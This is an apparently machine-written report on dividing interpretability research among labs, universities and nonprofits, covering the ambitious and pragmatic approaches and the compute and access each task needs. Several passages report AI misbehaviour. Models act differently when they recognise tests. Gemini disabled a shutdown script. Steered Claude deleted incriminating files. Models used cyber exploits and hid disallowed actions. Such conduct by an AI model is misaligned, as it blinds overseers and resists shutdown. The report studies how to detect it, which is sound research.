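# Dividing Interpretability Research Among AI Labs, Universities and Nonprofits

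## The two goals of interpretability and the three kinds of institution

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. The field exists because nobody writes the rules that these models follow. Systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on neural networks. A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts repeatedly until the outputs improve. Developers can read every weight and record every activation, meaning each number the network computes while it handles a particular input, but the numbers have no labels explaining what they represent. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, has called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

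Researchers look for structure in those numbers. A single artificial neuron, one of the network's small computing units, often seems to respond to several unrelated things, so much of the field has searched for features, patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to one recognisable idea. It has also searched for circuits, sets of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. The main tool for finding features has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features that people may be able to name. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* recounts the early excitement, when researchers found a feature for "God" in a toy network of 512 neurons and tens of millions of dollars followed. By 2024–2025 the researchers were confused again.

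Interpretability has a fairly direct link to safety. A developer can test what a model says and does, but a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will still pass. Studying the model's internals gives the developer a second source of evidence.

### Complete understanding and useful understanding

Ambitious interpretability aims at a complete or near-complete account of how a neural network computes its outputs. According to *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, success could let developers turn down the parts of a model that produce cheating or deception, and watch a deployed model's internals in real time for signs of either. The field is a long way from that. In a typical result from 2022, researchers studied how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave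 a drink to" with the name "Mary". They traced the behaviour to a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the components that carry information from one word's position to another's. Ambitious interpretability would extend that kind of account to everything a model does.

Pragmatic interpretability uses whatever partial understanding or simple method helps with a concrete safety problem, and measures success on a task. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the manifesto of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives an example from Anthropic. In Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions) had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

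Anthropic's interpretability researchers repaired the test with a very simple method, which Nanda describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week. They recorded the model's activations on two prompts, one telling it that it was in a test and the other that it was talking to a real user. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gave them a direction that roughly tracks "this is a test". They then reran the alignment tests while subtracting that direction from the model's activations, a kind of intervention called steering, and misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of roughly 8%. The figure is rough because steering only partly removed the problem. Nanda and colleagues also warn that in such work it is hard to verify that a change in behaviour comes from reduced test awareness and isn't a side effect of the intervention.

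### The case for ambitious work

Leo Gao (2025) argues for the complete account in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He works on interpretability at OpenAI, but said in a comment under the post that this was his personal opinion and that the rest of OpenAI's team might not share it.

Gao's main comparison is with fixing software. A programmer can insert print statements, which each show one value, and work out the fault over many runs. With a debugger, the programmer can inspect the program as it runs, which often exposes several false assumptions at once. Gao thinks that testing a model from outside is like using print statements, and that it works worst when two explanations predict the same visible behaviour. For example, an honest model and a scheming one (one that feigns cooperation while pursuing another aim) can give identical answers.

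He also wants knowledge that outlasts current models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work, will probably look very different from today's models. A safety method that works for unknown reasons could stop working at any point as models change. Someone who knows why the method works is more likely to predict which changes will break it, or at least to get a warning.

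Gao argues that researchers can measure progress in this kind of basic research, despite the common complaint that they can't, and he describes two kinds of test. For a feature, researchers write an explanation of when it activates, simulate the activations the explanation predicts, substitute these for the real ones, and check whether the model still performs. For a circuit, they disable everything outside it and check whether the model can still do the task. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and try to tighten them. Gao admits that this creates a bad incentive, because a paper with a stricter test tends to look no more impressive than the last one.

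As evidence of progress, Gao compares the 2022 circuit with his own group's recent work. The older circuit included more than 1,500 attention channels (over two dozen heads with 64 channels each) and left a whole class of layers unexplained. Gao and his colleagues trained new models with very few connections, a method they call circuit sparsity, and could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. As Gao acknowledges, the comparison is somewhat unfair, because his group built its models to be readable while the 2022 team studied an existing model. He is only guessing that the technique will extend to existing models. He hopes that a fully readable GPT-1 would teach researchers how to make a readable GPT-2. He concedes that full understanding may be impossible, but defends the work as a big bet that would be very valuable if it succeeded.

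A commenter under Gao's post questioned what "full understanding" could mean, since no human can hold all the detail in a large model. If it only means being able to answer specific questions given plenty of time, someone still has to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that would overturn the answers. If good but inconclusive arguments are enough, it is unclear how the ambitious goal differs from the pragmatic one. The commenter objected to the stated goal but wanted most of the research to continue as part of the field's portfolio (its whole allocation of people and money across approaches). Another commenter added an argument that Gao had left out. When developers select or train models against a warning signal, they reward models that evade it. Understanding the cause of bad behaviour might let developers correct that cause, and might also be harder to evade.

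Newer evidence for the ambitious side comes from Goodfire, an American startup. On 15 October 2026 its researcher Nick Cammarata published an essay claiming that neural networks are much more readable than the field had believed. According to the Hindustan Times report *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), Cammarata managed to interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023. With modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), quotes a preliminary estimate of roughly 90% for Qwen3-32B, a larger, newer open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). He cautions that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

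Nanda replied in the Hindustan Times that partly understanding each neuron guarantees little about the whole network. A neuron that responds to pointed objects could combine with one that responds to socks to form part of something dangerous. This point seems right but limited. If Cammarata's estimates hold up, ambitious researchers have a much better starting point than they thought, though a list of what neurons respond to still falls short of explaining how they compute an answer together.

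### The case for pragmatic work

Nanda and colleagues started with the ambitious goal but moved away from it during 2025, partly because they were disappointed with the results, including their own. Their most concrete example is sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which they spent much of 2024 working on. They measured progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct a model's activations from a limited number of features. The scores improved, but the team could not tell how much the improvement mattered, because they did not know how much error was tolerable or what a lower error would let anyone do.

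The team learned more by testing SAEs on practical tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built on SAE features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's activations directly), but this was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, or removing particular knowledge from a model. They did well at finding things that nobody had known to look for, such as a hidden goal that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Nanda reaches the same conclusion in his talk, saying that SAEs help a researcher who has no hypothesis yet but do worse than simpler methods when the researcher already knows which concept to find.

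This led the team to its central rule, which is to test work on a proxy task, meaning a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a goal nobody can test yet. If the goal is to find hidden aims in future systems, one proxy is to train a known aim into a current model and have researchers who haven't been told the aim try to extract it. Proxies can mislead. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which would score perfectly on a badly chosen benchmark but miss real strategic deception.

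The team pairs this rule with a preference for easy methods. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down in the middle of a task, the team first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The model appeared confused about which of two instructions to follow. When the researchers changed the prompt to state that shutdown took priority, the model complied every time, so they did not examine its internals.

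The team also gives technical reasons to doubt that complete reverse engineering is near. Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap (this is superposition, which Cammarata now disputes). When an experimenter disables one part, other parts can compensate, which makes the result harder to interpret. SAEs still have a substantial error that shows no sign of disappearing. Most existing techniques also struggle with large models that reason at length and use tools, and the behaviour that now worries people involves these models.

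Neither Gao nor Nanda's team at DeepMind asks the other to stop. The DeepMind team calls ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several", and thinks the marginal researcher, the next person to join or switch, will usually achieve more on pragmatic problems. The sharper disagreement is over how to judge ambitious work. Gao would score it on faithfulness and readability, with increasingly strict tests, while the DeepMind team would score it like all other work, by what it achieves on tasks. They also disagree about small models. Gao treats them as a first step toward larger ones, whereas the DeepMind team considers tiny models so different from frontier systems that findings may be mere quirks, and wants a stronger justification before anyone starts studying them. Funders will interpret the same results differently depending on which side they take on these two points.

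### Who pays, who chooses and who owns the results

Three kinds of institution do most of this research. A lab here means a company that trains frontier AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Investors and customers fund it, and Anthropic recently joined the stock market (HuffPost Greece, *Anthropic*, 2026). Management decides what people work on and can reassign them quickly. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026), reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff onto alignment, security and monitoring projects and was moving more than 100 others. The company owns the models and the findings, so it decides whether to publish, and it often does. For example, *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) released the code for an improved tool that reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation.

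Universities get money from government grants, foundations, tuition fees and sometimes companies. A professor picks the research questions, limited by what grant panels will fund, reviewers will accept and a doctoral student can finish. The university often holds the rights to patents and software, but researchers expect to publish their findings, and their careers depend on doing so.

A nonprofit is a research organisation outside both universities and companies that depends mainly on grants and donations. Its leaders set the agenda, though a few funders may in practice decide which agendas continue. One such funder is the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *AI #163* (Mowshowitz, 2026) passes on its call for applications, particularly to projects with American charitable status. The nonprofit owns what it produces and usually has little reason to keep it private, since it has no model to sell.

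Startups such as Goodfire don't fit neatly into the three kinds of institution. Investors fund them, as they do AI labs, but the startups don't have to train frontier models. A startup can also become part of a lab. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026) reports talks between OpenAI and Goodfire over a possible acquisition or partnership. Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute don't fit neatly either, because taxpayers fund them, as they do much university research, but a government sets their mission.

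The categories describe employers, and researchers often cross between them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a survey of the field's unsolved questions, has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard, MIT and the nonprofits EleutherAI and FAR AI. Bilal Chughtai is listed on that paper under Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and by the end of the year he had co-written the DeepMind team's manifesto.

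### Why the division matters now

Funders have less reason than they did for several years to assume that the labs will pursue the ambitious goal themselves. DeepMind's team announced its change of direction on 1 December 2025, and Anthropic's did so on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the Anthropic team's primary focus had historically been a long-term agenda to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking models into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. Over the previous year, the team had shifted substantially towards research that it expected to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

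Lindsey's reasons come more from events at the labs than from disappointment with the old agenda. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch problems, and that check may be getting weaker. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and Lindsey cites a similar report from OpenAI that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also misbehaved outside the laboratory, using cyber exploits against real people and systems and trying to cover up disallowed actions. Somebody has to work out why, which often requires knowing what was happening inside the model when it acted.

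Alongside its applied work, the team described in the update does basic science on how models think and generalise, and new research that describes model cognition at different levels of abstraction. Its main focus is no longer the full decomposition of a model into parts, which is close to what Gao means by the ambitious goal. OpenAI may be an exception among the large labs, given Gao's work on circuit sparsity there, but he speaks only for himself in his post.

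So somebody now has to decide whether universities and nonprofits should take up more of the ambitious work, whether labs should keep some of it, and who else should do the pragmatic work. Two often-confused terms from economics help with that decision. An institution has an absolute advantage in a kind of research if it produces more of it per researcher-year than another institution does. It has a comparative advantage if it gives up less of its other work than the other institution would to produce the same amount.

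## Listing the research tasks and what each one needs

An institution's comparative advantage is in particular tasks, so dividing up the field requires a list of those tasks. The labels "ambitious" and "pragmatic" are too coarse for this, and they describe what a researcher hopes to achieve. A funder has to know what the researcher needs: how much computing power, which models, how much time, what skills, and some way to tell whether the work succeeded.

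The ambitious work that Gao lists as promising in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* needs different resources. His list includes his own group's work on circuit sparsity, Anthropic's method for tracing circuits, attempts to break a network's weights into simple components, and a branch of learning theory that might explain how models generalise. A mathematician can make progress on learning theory with a whiteboard and some small experiments, but tracing circuits in Claude requires access to its weights.

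Pragmatic interpretability also includes tasks with different needs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives two examples of what people who work with model internals do well: steering a model so that it stops noticing tests, and using probes to build monitors that take little compute. Steering Claude in this way required access to a model that Anthropic had not yet released, but a student can train a probe on an open-weight model.

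### Seven tasks

About seven tasks are enough to separate most of the work that has different needs.

Theorists try to define what would count as an explanation of a network, and look for general procedures that produce one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, works mainly on this. Its paper *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows how to estimate a simple network's average error without running it on any examples. The method is much more efficient than sampling, but only for wide, untrained networks with random weights. Work like this mostly needs people, and in *Returning to ARC* the organisation's new executive director expects it to grow quickly.

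Other researchers try to explain tiny trained models completely, which can require very little equipment. For example, the Bau Lab, a university research group, publishes puzzles in which the solver works out the algorithm inside a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) with only one or two layers. The solver needs only a notebook that runs in a web browser.

A third approach is to train models that are easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, takes this approach.

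To build a feature dictionary, researchers train a sparse autoencoder or similar network on a large model's activations and label the features it finds. The result is a tool for other researchers, like Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's dictionaries for its open-weight Gemma models. Feature dictionaries often have millions of features, so building them takes a lot of engineering.

To trace circuits in a frontier model, researchers usually start from such a dictionary and follow how the active features influence one another as the model produces an answer. Anthropic has done this for a range of behaviours in its production models. Gao and colleagues point out that the method doesn't fully explain which tokens attention heads attend to. The general connections between features are also so noisy that researchers have to trace each prompt separately to get a clean circuit.

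Auditors examine a model shortly before release, looking for misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss. After release, monitors check the model's activity as it runs and flag anything suspicious. A simple monitor takes few resources to build, but finding out whether it works on cases its builders never saw is harder.

Nobody publishes standard requirements for these tasks, so the entries below are rough judgements based on published projects. The durations are the least certain.

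| Task | Compute | Model access | Duration | Specialist skill | How to check success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Low | None, or toy networks | Years, with no natural end | Mathematics | Proofs; comparison with sampling |
| Full explanation of tiny models | Very low; a laptop will do | Tiny public models | Months to years per model | Mathematics and patient reverse engineering | Predict the model's accuracy from its weights |
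| Training models built to be interpretable | High for what the model can do | None; researchers train their own | Months to years | Training and optimisation | Disable everything outside the circuit, then only the circuit |
| Training feature dictionaries for large models | High, and rising with model size | Activations of the large model | Months | Large-scale engineering | Reconstruction error; usefulness on a task |
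| Tracing circuits in frontier models | High | Weights and activations of a frontier model | Months for the tools, then prompt by prompt | Engineering and interpretation of features | Change a traced part and compare the output with the prediction |
| Auditing a model before release | Moderate | The unreleased model's internals, ideally with earlier versions | Days or weeks, repeated for each model | Interpretability and test design | Change in behaviour, compared with random interventions |
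| Building and testing monitors | Low to moderate | Open-weight models for development, the deployed model for use | Weeks to months, then upkeep | Machine learning and knowledge of the threat | Detection and false-alarm rates on unfamiliar cases |

Two of the ambitious tasks need the least equipment of any in the table, and auditing needs access that only the developer can give. Three projects show how large these differences are.

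### AlgZoo: ambitious work on a laptop

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, or learned numbers. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

These networks read one number at a time and keep a short list of values, called the hidden state, as their memory. If *h* is the hidden state and *x* is the next number, each step computes

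new *h* = max(0, *A*·*h* + *b*·*x*)

where *A* and *b* are learned weights and max(0, …) turns negative values into zero. After the last number, another set of weights, *C*, converts the hidden state into a score for each position, and the highest score is the network's answer. A network with 16 hidden values that reads ten numbers has 256 weights in *A*, 16 in *b* and 160 in *C*, which makes 432.

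Under ARC's unusually strict definition of an explanation, the researcher must estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from its structure. Running the network on thousands of random lists and counting the mistakes would give a good estimate, but ARC doesn't count it as an explanation because it only generalises from examples. If a network chooses between ten positions, an accuracy estimate of 10% does count, though it is very crude.

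ARC judges these estimates in two ways. The easier test compares the estimate's error with the error of random sampling using the same amount of computation. The harder test, surprise accounting, measures in bits how much of the network's performance still looks like a coincidence. The total rises with every fact about the weights that the researcher had to check and could not have predicted, and with any remaining gap between the estimate and the true accuracy. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it.

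One successful example is a network with ten weights that takes two numbers as input. The difference between its two scores is *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, where the coefficients change only when the inputs move from one of six regions to another. In four regions, ARC could show that the network always answers correctly by checking which coefficient is larger. In the other two, the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the line where the network switches its answer is tilted slightly away from the correct line. The sliver between the two lines covers about 1 in 13,000 (2π × 2,048) of the possible inputs, which is very close to the error rate that ARC measured. Estimating the error rate this precisely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. The total surprise is about 40 bits, which ARC thinks plausibly matches the optimisation involved.

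Checking every region quickly becomes impractical because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For a network with 32 weights, ARC used approximate symmetries to shorten the work, and says it more or less understands the result. ARC does not fully understand the next network it studied closely, which has 432 weights and is right 95.3% of the time.

The researchers did work out what some neurons in this larger network do. One roughly stores the largest number so far, leaving out the latest. Another records how much the latest number raised that maximum. Three more compare the latest number with a maximum. For one of them the maximum covers every number so far, and for the other two it leaves out one earlier number. ARC then used this idea to design by hand a 22-neuron network that is 99% accurate. However, most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network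 have denser connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in its design. The researchers also had no way to account for the errors in their approximations, which grow as the neurons become more complex. So they can describe parts of the network but can't derive its 95.3% accuracy from its weights. ARC has published this as an open challenge, and would regard matching random sampling on most of its larger networks as a major breakthrough.

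This is a discouraging result for anyone who hopes to explain a model with billions of weights. ARC argues that the field has put too little effort into such cases. A large language model can easily do these tasks, so ARC thinks fully understanding it practically requires fully understanding the small networks first. The DeepMind team's doubts about tiny models apply here too, since the tricks in a 432-weight network might never appear in Gemini. Whichever side is right, the work needs mathematically strong people and plenty of time, but no access from a lab.

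### Weight-sparse transformers: simple circuits, expensive training

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to many others, so a researcher tracing one connection soon has thousands to trace. Gao and colleagues trained transformers without most of these connections by setting all but the largest weights in every weight matrix to zero after each training step. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

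The models learned from Python code, and the team wrote 20 simple tasks to test them. Each task is a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task to a fixed standard when every other part of the model was disabled by freezing its activation at the average over the training data. When the team instead disabled only the circuit, the model did very badly. Together, the tests show that the circuit is both sufficient and necessary for the task.

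On average across the tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes (neurons and channels) and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. A later attention head finds the mark and copies its type to where the string has to end.

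The team also used a circuit to predict a mistake on a task about nested lists. The circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. If the model works this way, a very long list should dilute the average, and the model should close a nested list with one bracket when it needs two. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the explanation is at least partly right. It should also satisfy the DeepMind team, since *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accepts hand-made examples that fool a model as a proxy task for understanding.

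The evidence covers a narrow range, though. The team spent roughly a researcher-day interpreting each of three circuits by hand, all for tasks chosen because they looked simple. On harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other jobs. The team also says that freezing parts of the model at their average values is an imperfect test of whether a circuit reflects what the model does.

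The main requirement is computing power. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. That is affordable for some projects at the scale of GPT-2 but not at the scale of a frontier model, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They have not yet kept models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They hope to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3 and use the patterns that recur across them to learn what to look for in frontier models.

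They also tried to connect the method to existing models by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an ordinary model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. The effect was weaker on the only other task they tried, and they call the results preliminary.

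Training the models for this project requires a lot of computing power and engineering, but the team published its models, circuits and code, so other institutions can study the circuits without repeating the training. A follow-up, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, tests whether researchers can understand individual weights across all the training data, not just on one chosen task, and uses a language model to automate the work.

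### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5: pragmatic work inside a lab

Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 used much simpler methods but needed far more access. The model's *System Card* (2025), which reports the company's safety tests, is the main source. Anthropic believes this work was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release.

The team first trained a sparse autoencoder on a version of the model saved partway through the later stages of training, then used it to compare an early version with the final one. On the alignment tests, features for fake or suspicious content and for machine-generated text were more active in the final version, which suggested that the model was increasingly representing the tests as artificial.

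In the main experiment, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, the model misbehaved in none of them, and in over 80% it remarked that the scenario looked like a test. The researchers then steered the model by suppressing 14 directions in its activations that they suspected of supporting its awareness of being tested. Ten came from sparse autoencoder features and four from pairs of contrasting prompts.

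Every direction reduced how often the model mentioned a test, but the effect on its behaviour varied a lot. Anthropic reports a maximum misbehaviour rate of 8–9%, with most directions between 1% and 5% or at zero. The widely repeated "0% to roughly 8%" is therefore the strongest result from 14 attempts on one set of scenarios. It doesn't establish how often the model misbehaves when it believes a situation is real.

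The sample was also small. Eight bad responses out of 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15% (a 95% Wilson interval), and picking the highest of 14 results tends to exaggerate the effect. Anthropic stresses that even the steered model did no worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios. These 100 scenarios alone are weak evidence for that claim, since 11% is well inside the interval.

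Other tests support it better. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised the new model's misbehaviour from zero to at most a few percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40%. In scenarios about financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero whatever the researchers suppressed. Test awareness seems to explain some of the new model's good behaviour, but probably not most of it.

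Steering can also cause misbehaviour by damaging the model. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about it in writing, though models that misbehave without steering usually do. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may simply have impaired the model's reasoning. The researchers set the steering strength by trial and error, looking for the largest effect that didn't make the output incoherent, and used a classifier to remove garbled responses.

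As a check, the researchers steered with ten random features at the same strength as the chosen features, and saw no misbehaviour. This is fairly good evidence that the chosen features matter. It is weaker evidence about the directions from prompt pairs, because the researchers did not adjust those to the same strength. This matters if the best result came from a prompt pair, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports. A direction could also mix test awareness with something else, such as a tendency to behave ethically. Anthropic considers this unlikely, since the prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out.

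The team also tested whether the features could detect misbehaviour. They collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, because the final version produced too few that didn't mention a test. Among the responses that didn't mention one, the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. Suppressing a direction can therefore change a model's behaviour even when reading that direction would be a poor way to monitor it. This is a good reason to list audits and monitors as separate tasks, although both are pragmatic and use similar tools.

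Very little of this experiment required advanced methods, but the researchers needed the internals of an unreleased model, saved versions from its training, and people who could do the work before the release date. Outside testers had much less information. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, which also tested the model, could not rule out that test awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception. Testers who see only a model's answers can't run the steering experiment to investigate that possibility.

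Outsiders can still help to develop the method. Hua worked on a similar project at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, using models that his team had deliberately trained to behave differently during tests. Because researchers know what they trained into such a model, they can check whether steering removes the test awareness, which Anthropic couldn't check directly in Claude. They can therefore answer the question about side effects better than the audit did, but they can't determine from these models whether Anthropic's next model is safe to release.

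Someone also has to repeat the audit for each new model. In its assessment of the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did, and that it seems largely able to distinguish tests from real use internally. The effects on behaviour have so far been modest.

### How to recognise a bad task list

The clearest warning sign is a single label that covers tasks with very different needs. Suppose a foundation has one budget line for "ambitious interpretability" and receives two proposals. One team wants to explain tiny models and needs $2,000 of computing power, while the other wants to trace circuits in a frontier model and needs $2 million (both figures are invented). The average is about $1 million, which is about 500 times what the first team needs and half of what the second needs. Even with full funding, the second team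 may be unable to start, because money doesn't buy access to a lab's weights. The foundation would make better decisions with two budget lines.

A single project can also contain tasks with different needs. Anyone who lists "weight-sparse transformers" as one task will probably give all of it to an institution that can afford the training, although much of the later work requires only a day of careful reading per circuit. Likewise, "steering against test awareness" sounds like a job for a lab when it is listed as one task, but the method could be developed elsewhere before a lab uses it on an unreleased model.

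Lists organised by technique have a similar problem. "Sparse autoencoder research" could mean building a public dictionary for an open-weight model, which outsiders can check, or comparing private versions of Claude a few weeks before release. The access and deadlines for these two tasks are very different.

A list can also be too long. A task is worth splitting only when its parts might go to different institutions or need different evidence of success. There is little point in listing AlgZoo's four families of networks separately, because the same people could study all four on the same laptop.

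## Checking who has the compute and the models

Several interpretability tasks clearly don't need a frontier model and thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that run neural networks). If every task did, it would make sense to choose the simplest division of labour and leave all the research to the labs, which have the most computing power and the best models. But rating a task's computing needs as "low" or "high" only helps a funder who knows how much computing power universities and nonprofits have.

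### How many GPUs researchers use

In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) identified 5,889 papers on foundation models (large general-purpose models that other people adapt) accepted at eight leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2024. They used a language model to extract hardware details from the papers and surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers.

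The median accepted paper used four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few projects used very large numbers of them. Academic and industry papers did not differ significantly in how many GPUs they used. Only pre-training, or training a model from scratch, needed significantly more GPUs than other kinds of work. In the survey, the median project involved four people and took 123 days.

These figures probably make outsiders look better equipped than they are. Published papers leave out projects that researchers abandoned or never started for lack of hardware. Only about one paper in six gave its number of GPUs, and when the team compared 140 papers with their authors' answers, 46% of the authors had used more GPUs than the paper indicated. Counting GPUs also treats an old chip and a new one as equal. When Hao and colleagues measured operations per second, they found a clearer link between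 computing power and the number of papers an institution published, particularly in industry.

Still, four GPUs seems a fair figure for a typical academic. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a separate 2024 survey of academic AI researchers. A typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

Public programmes can also provide compute and models. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024 to give researchers computing time, data and models. Allen and Taufer report that it supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, while MeriTalk reports an NSF count of more than 800 research projects. The programme relies partly on donors, and the NSF lists over 25 private-sector partners,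 including large technology companies.

In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026), which will lead the centre, says the award creates the organisation, services and coordination for a national resource. The award comes to $7 million a year, mostly for running the system, so it is little help in estimating how many GPU-hours a professor can expect. ACCESS, an older NSF programme that allocates time on national computing systems, is also in transition because its current award ends in 2027.

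Access to these national systems has been uneven. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities (the most research-intensive in the United States) made up about 71% of users and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. A grant for computing time will therefore probably make more difference at a smaller university.

### What four GPUs can do

Four GPUs running nonstop for 123 days provide about 11,800 GPU-hours. Actual use would be lower, because GPUs sit idle while people write, think and fix bugs.

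The rough estimates below convert those hours into interpretability work. They start with an open-weight model the size of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights, 32 layers, and activations that are lists of 4,096 numbers at each layer. Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), and training a network takes about six. The most common GPU in Hao and colleagues' data, Nvidia's A100, can do up to 312 trillion operations a second. The estimates assume researchers achieve 40% of this speed and store each number in two bytes.

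Suppose a student wants to train a probe on 10,000 texts of 500 tokens each. The student first runs an 8-billion-parameter model over all 5 million tokens, which takes 2 × 8 billion × 5 million operations, or about 11 minutes on one GPU. Saving one layer's activations takes 41 GB, which fits on a laptop. Training the probe takes a few more minutes.

An SAE needs far more data. For one with 65,536 features trained on 1 billion tokens, collecting the activations takes about 36 GPU-hours. The SAE has about 537 million weights, so training it takes about 7 more GPU-hours.

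| Job | GPU-hours | Storage for activations | Share of 11,800 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on one layer of the 8-billion-weight model | 0.2 | 41 GB | Almost nothing |
| SAE with 65,536 features on one layer of the same model | 43 | 8 TB | 0.4% |
| One such SAE for each of the 32 layers | 265 | 262 TB | 2% |
| SAE with 1 million features on one layer of a 70-billion-weight model, with 10 billion tokens | 5,300 | 164 TB | 45% |

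Each of these figures covers one successful run, but research involves many failed ones. If failures and repeated runs multiply the compute by ten, SAEs for every layer of the smaller model take 22% of the allocation, and the large SAE needs about four and a half times the allocation. Storage can run out before GPU time does. Researchers can avoid storing the activations by passing them straight to the SAE and discarding them, but then they must rerun the model for every new attempt.

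The four GPUs can train only small models from scratch. They can do about 5 × 10²¹ operations in 123 days. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-5, which is about 12,000 times as many, but labels this figure speculative. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train as ordinary models of the same ability, but are just about possible at a small scale. The academic allocation is enough to train a readable equivalent of an ordinary model the size of GPT-2 Small trained on 7 to 70 billion tokens.

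So the gap in computing power hardly affects work on probes, and universities can still build modest feature dictionaries. They can't build large dictionaries, or readable models much beyond GPT-2, without a lot more hardware.

### Six levels of access

More GPUs don't help a researcher who can't access the model they want to study. Access comes in several levels, and each makes different tasks possible. Researchers can work on theory, tiny models and models they train themselves without access to anyone else's model.

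| Access | What the researcher can do | Tasks it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Text output only | Send prompts, read the answers and any visible reasoning | Tests of behaviour; finding oddities for others to explain |
| Activations and gradients | Record and change what the model computes, and measure how strongly each part affects the output | Probes, monitors, steering, feature dictionaries and much circuit tracing |
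| Weights | Run the model privately and read its connections directly | All of the above, plus explanations that start from the weights |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further | Building test models with a known hidden aim, then checking whether auditors can find it |
| Training checkpoints | Compare versions saved at different points in training | Finding when a behaviour appeared; fuller audits before release |
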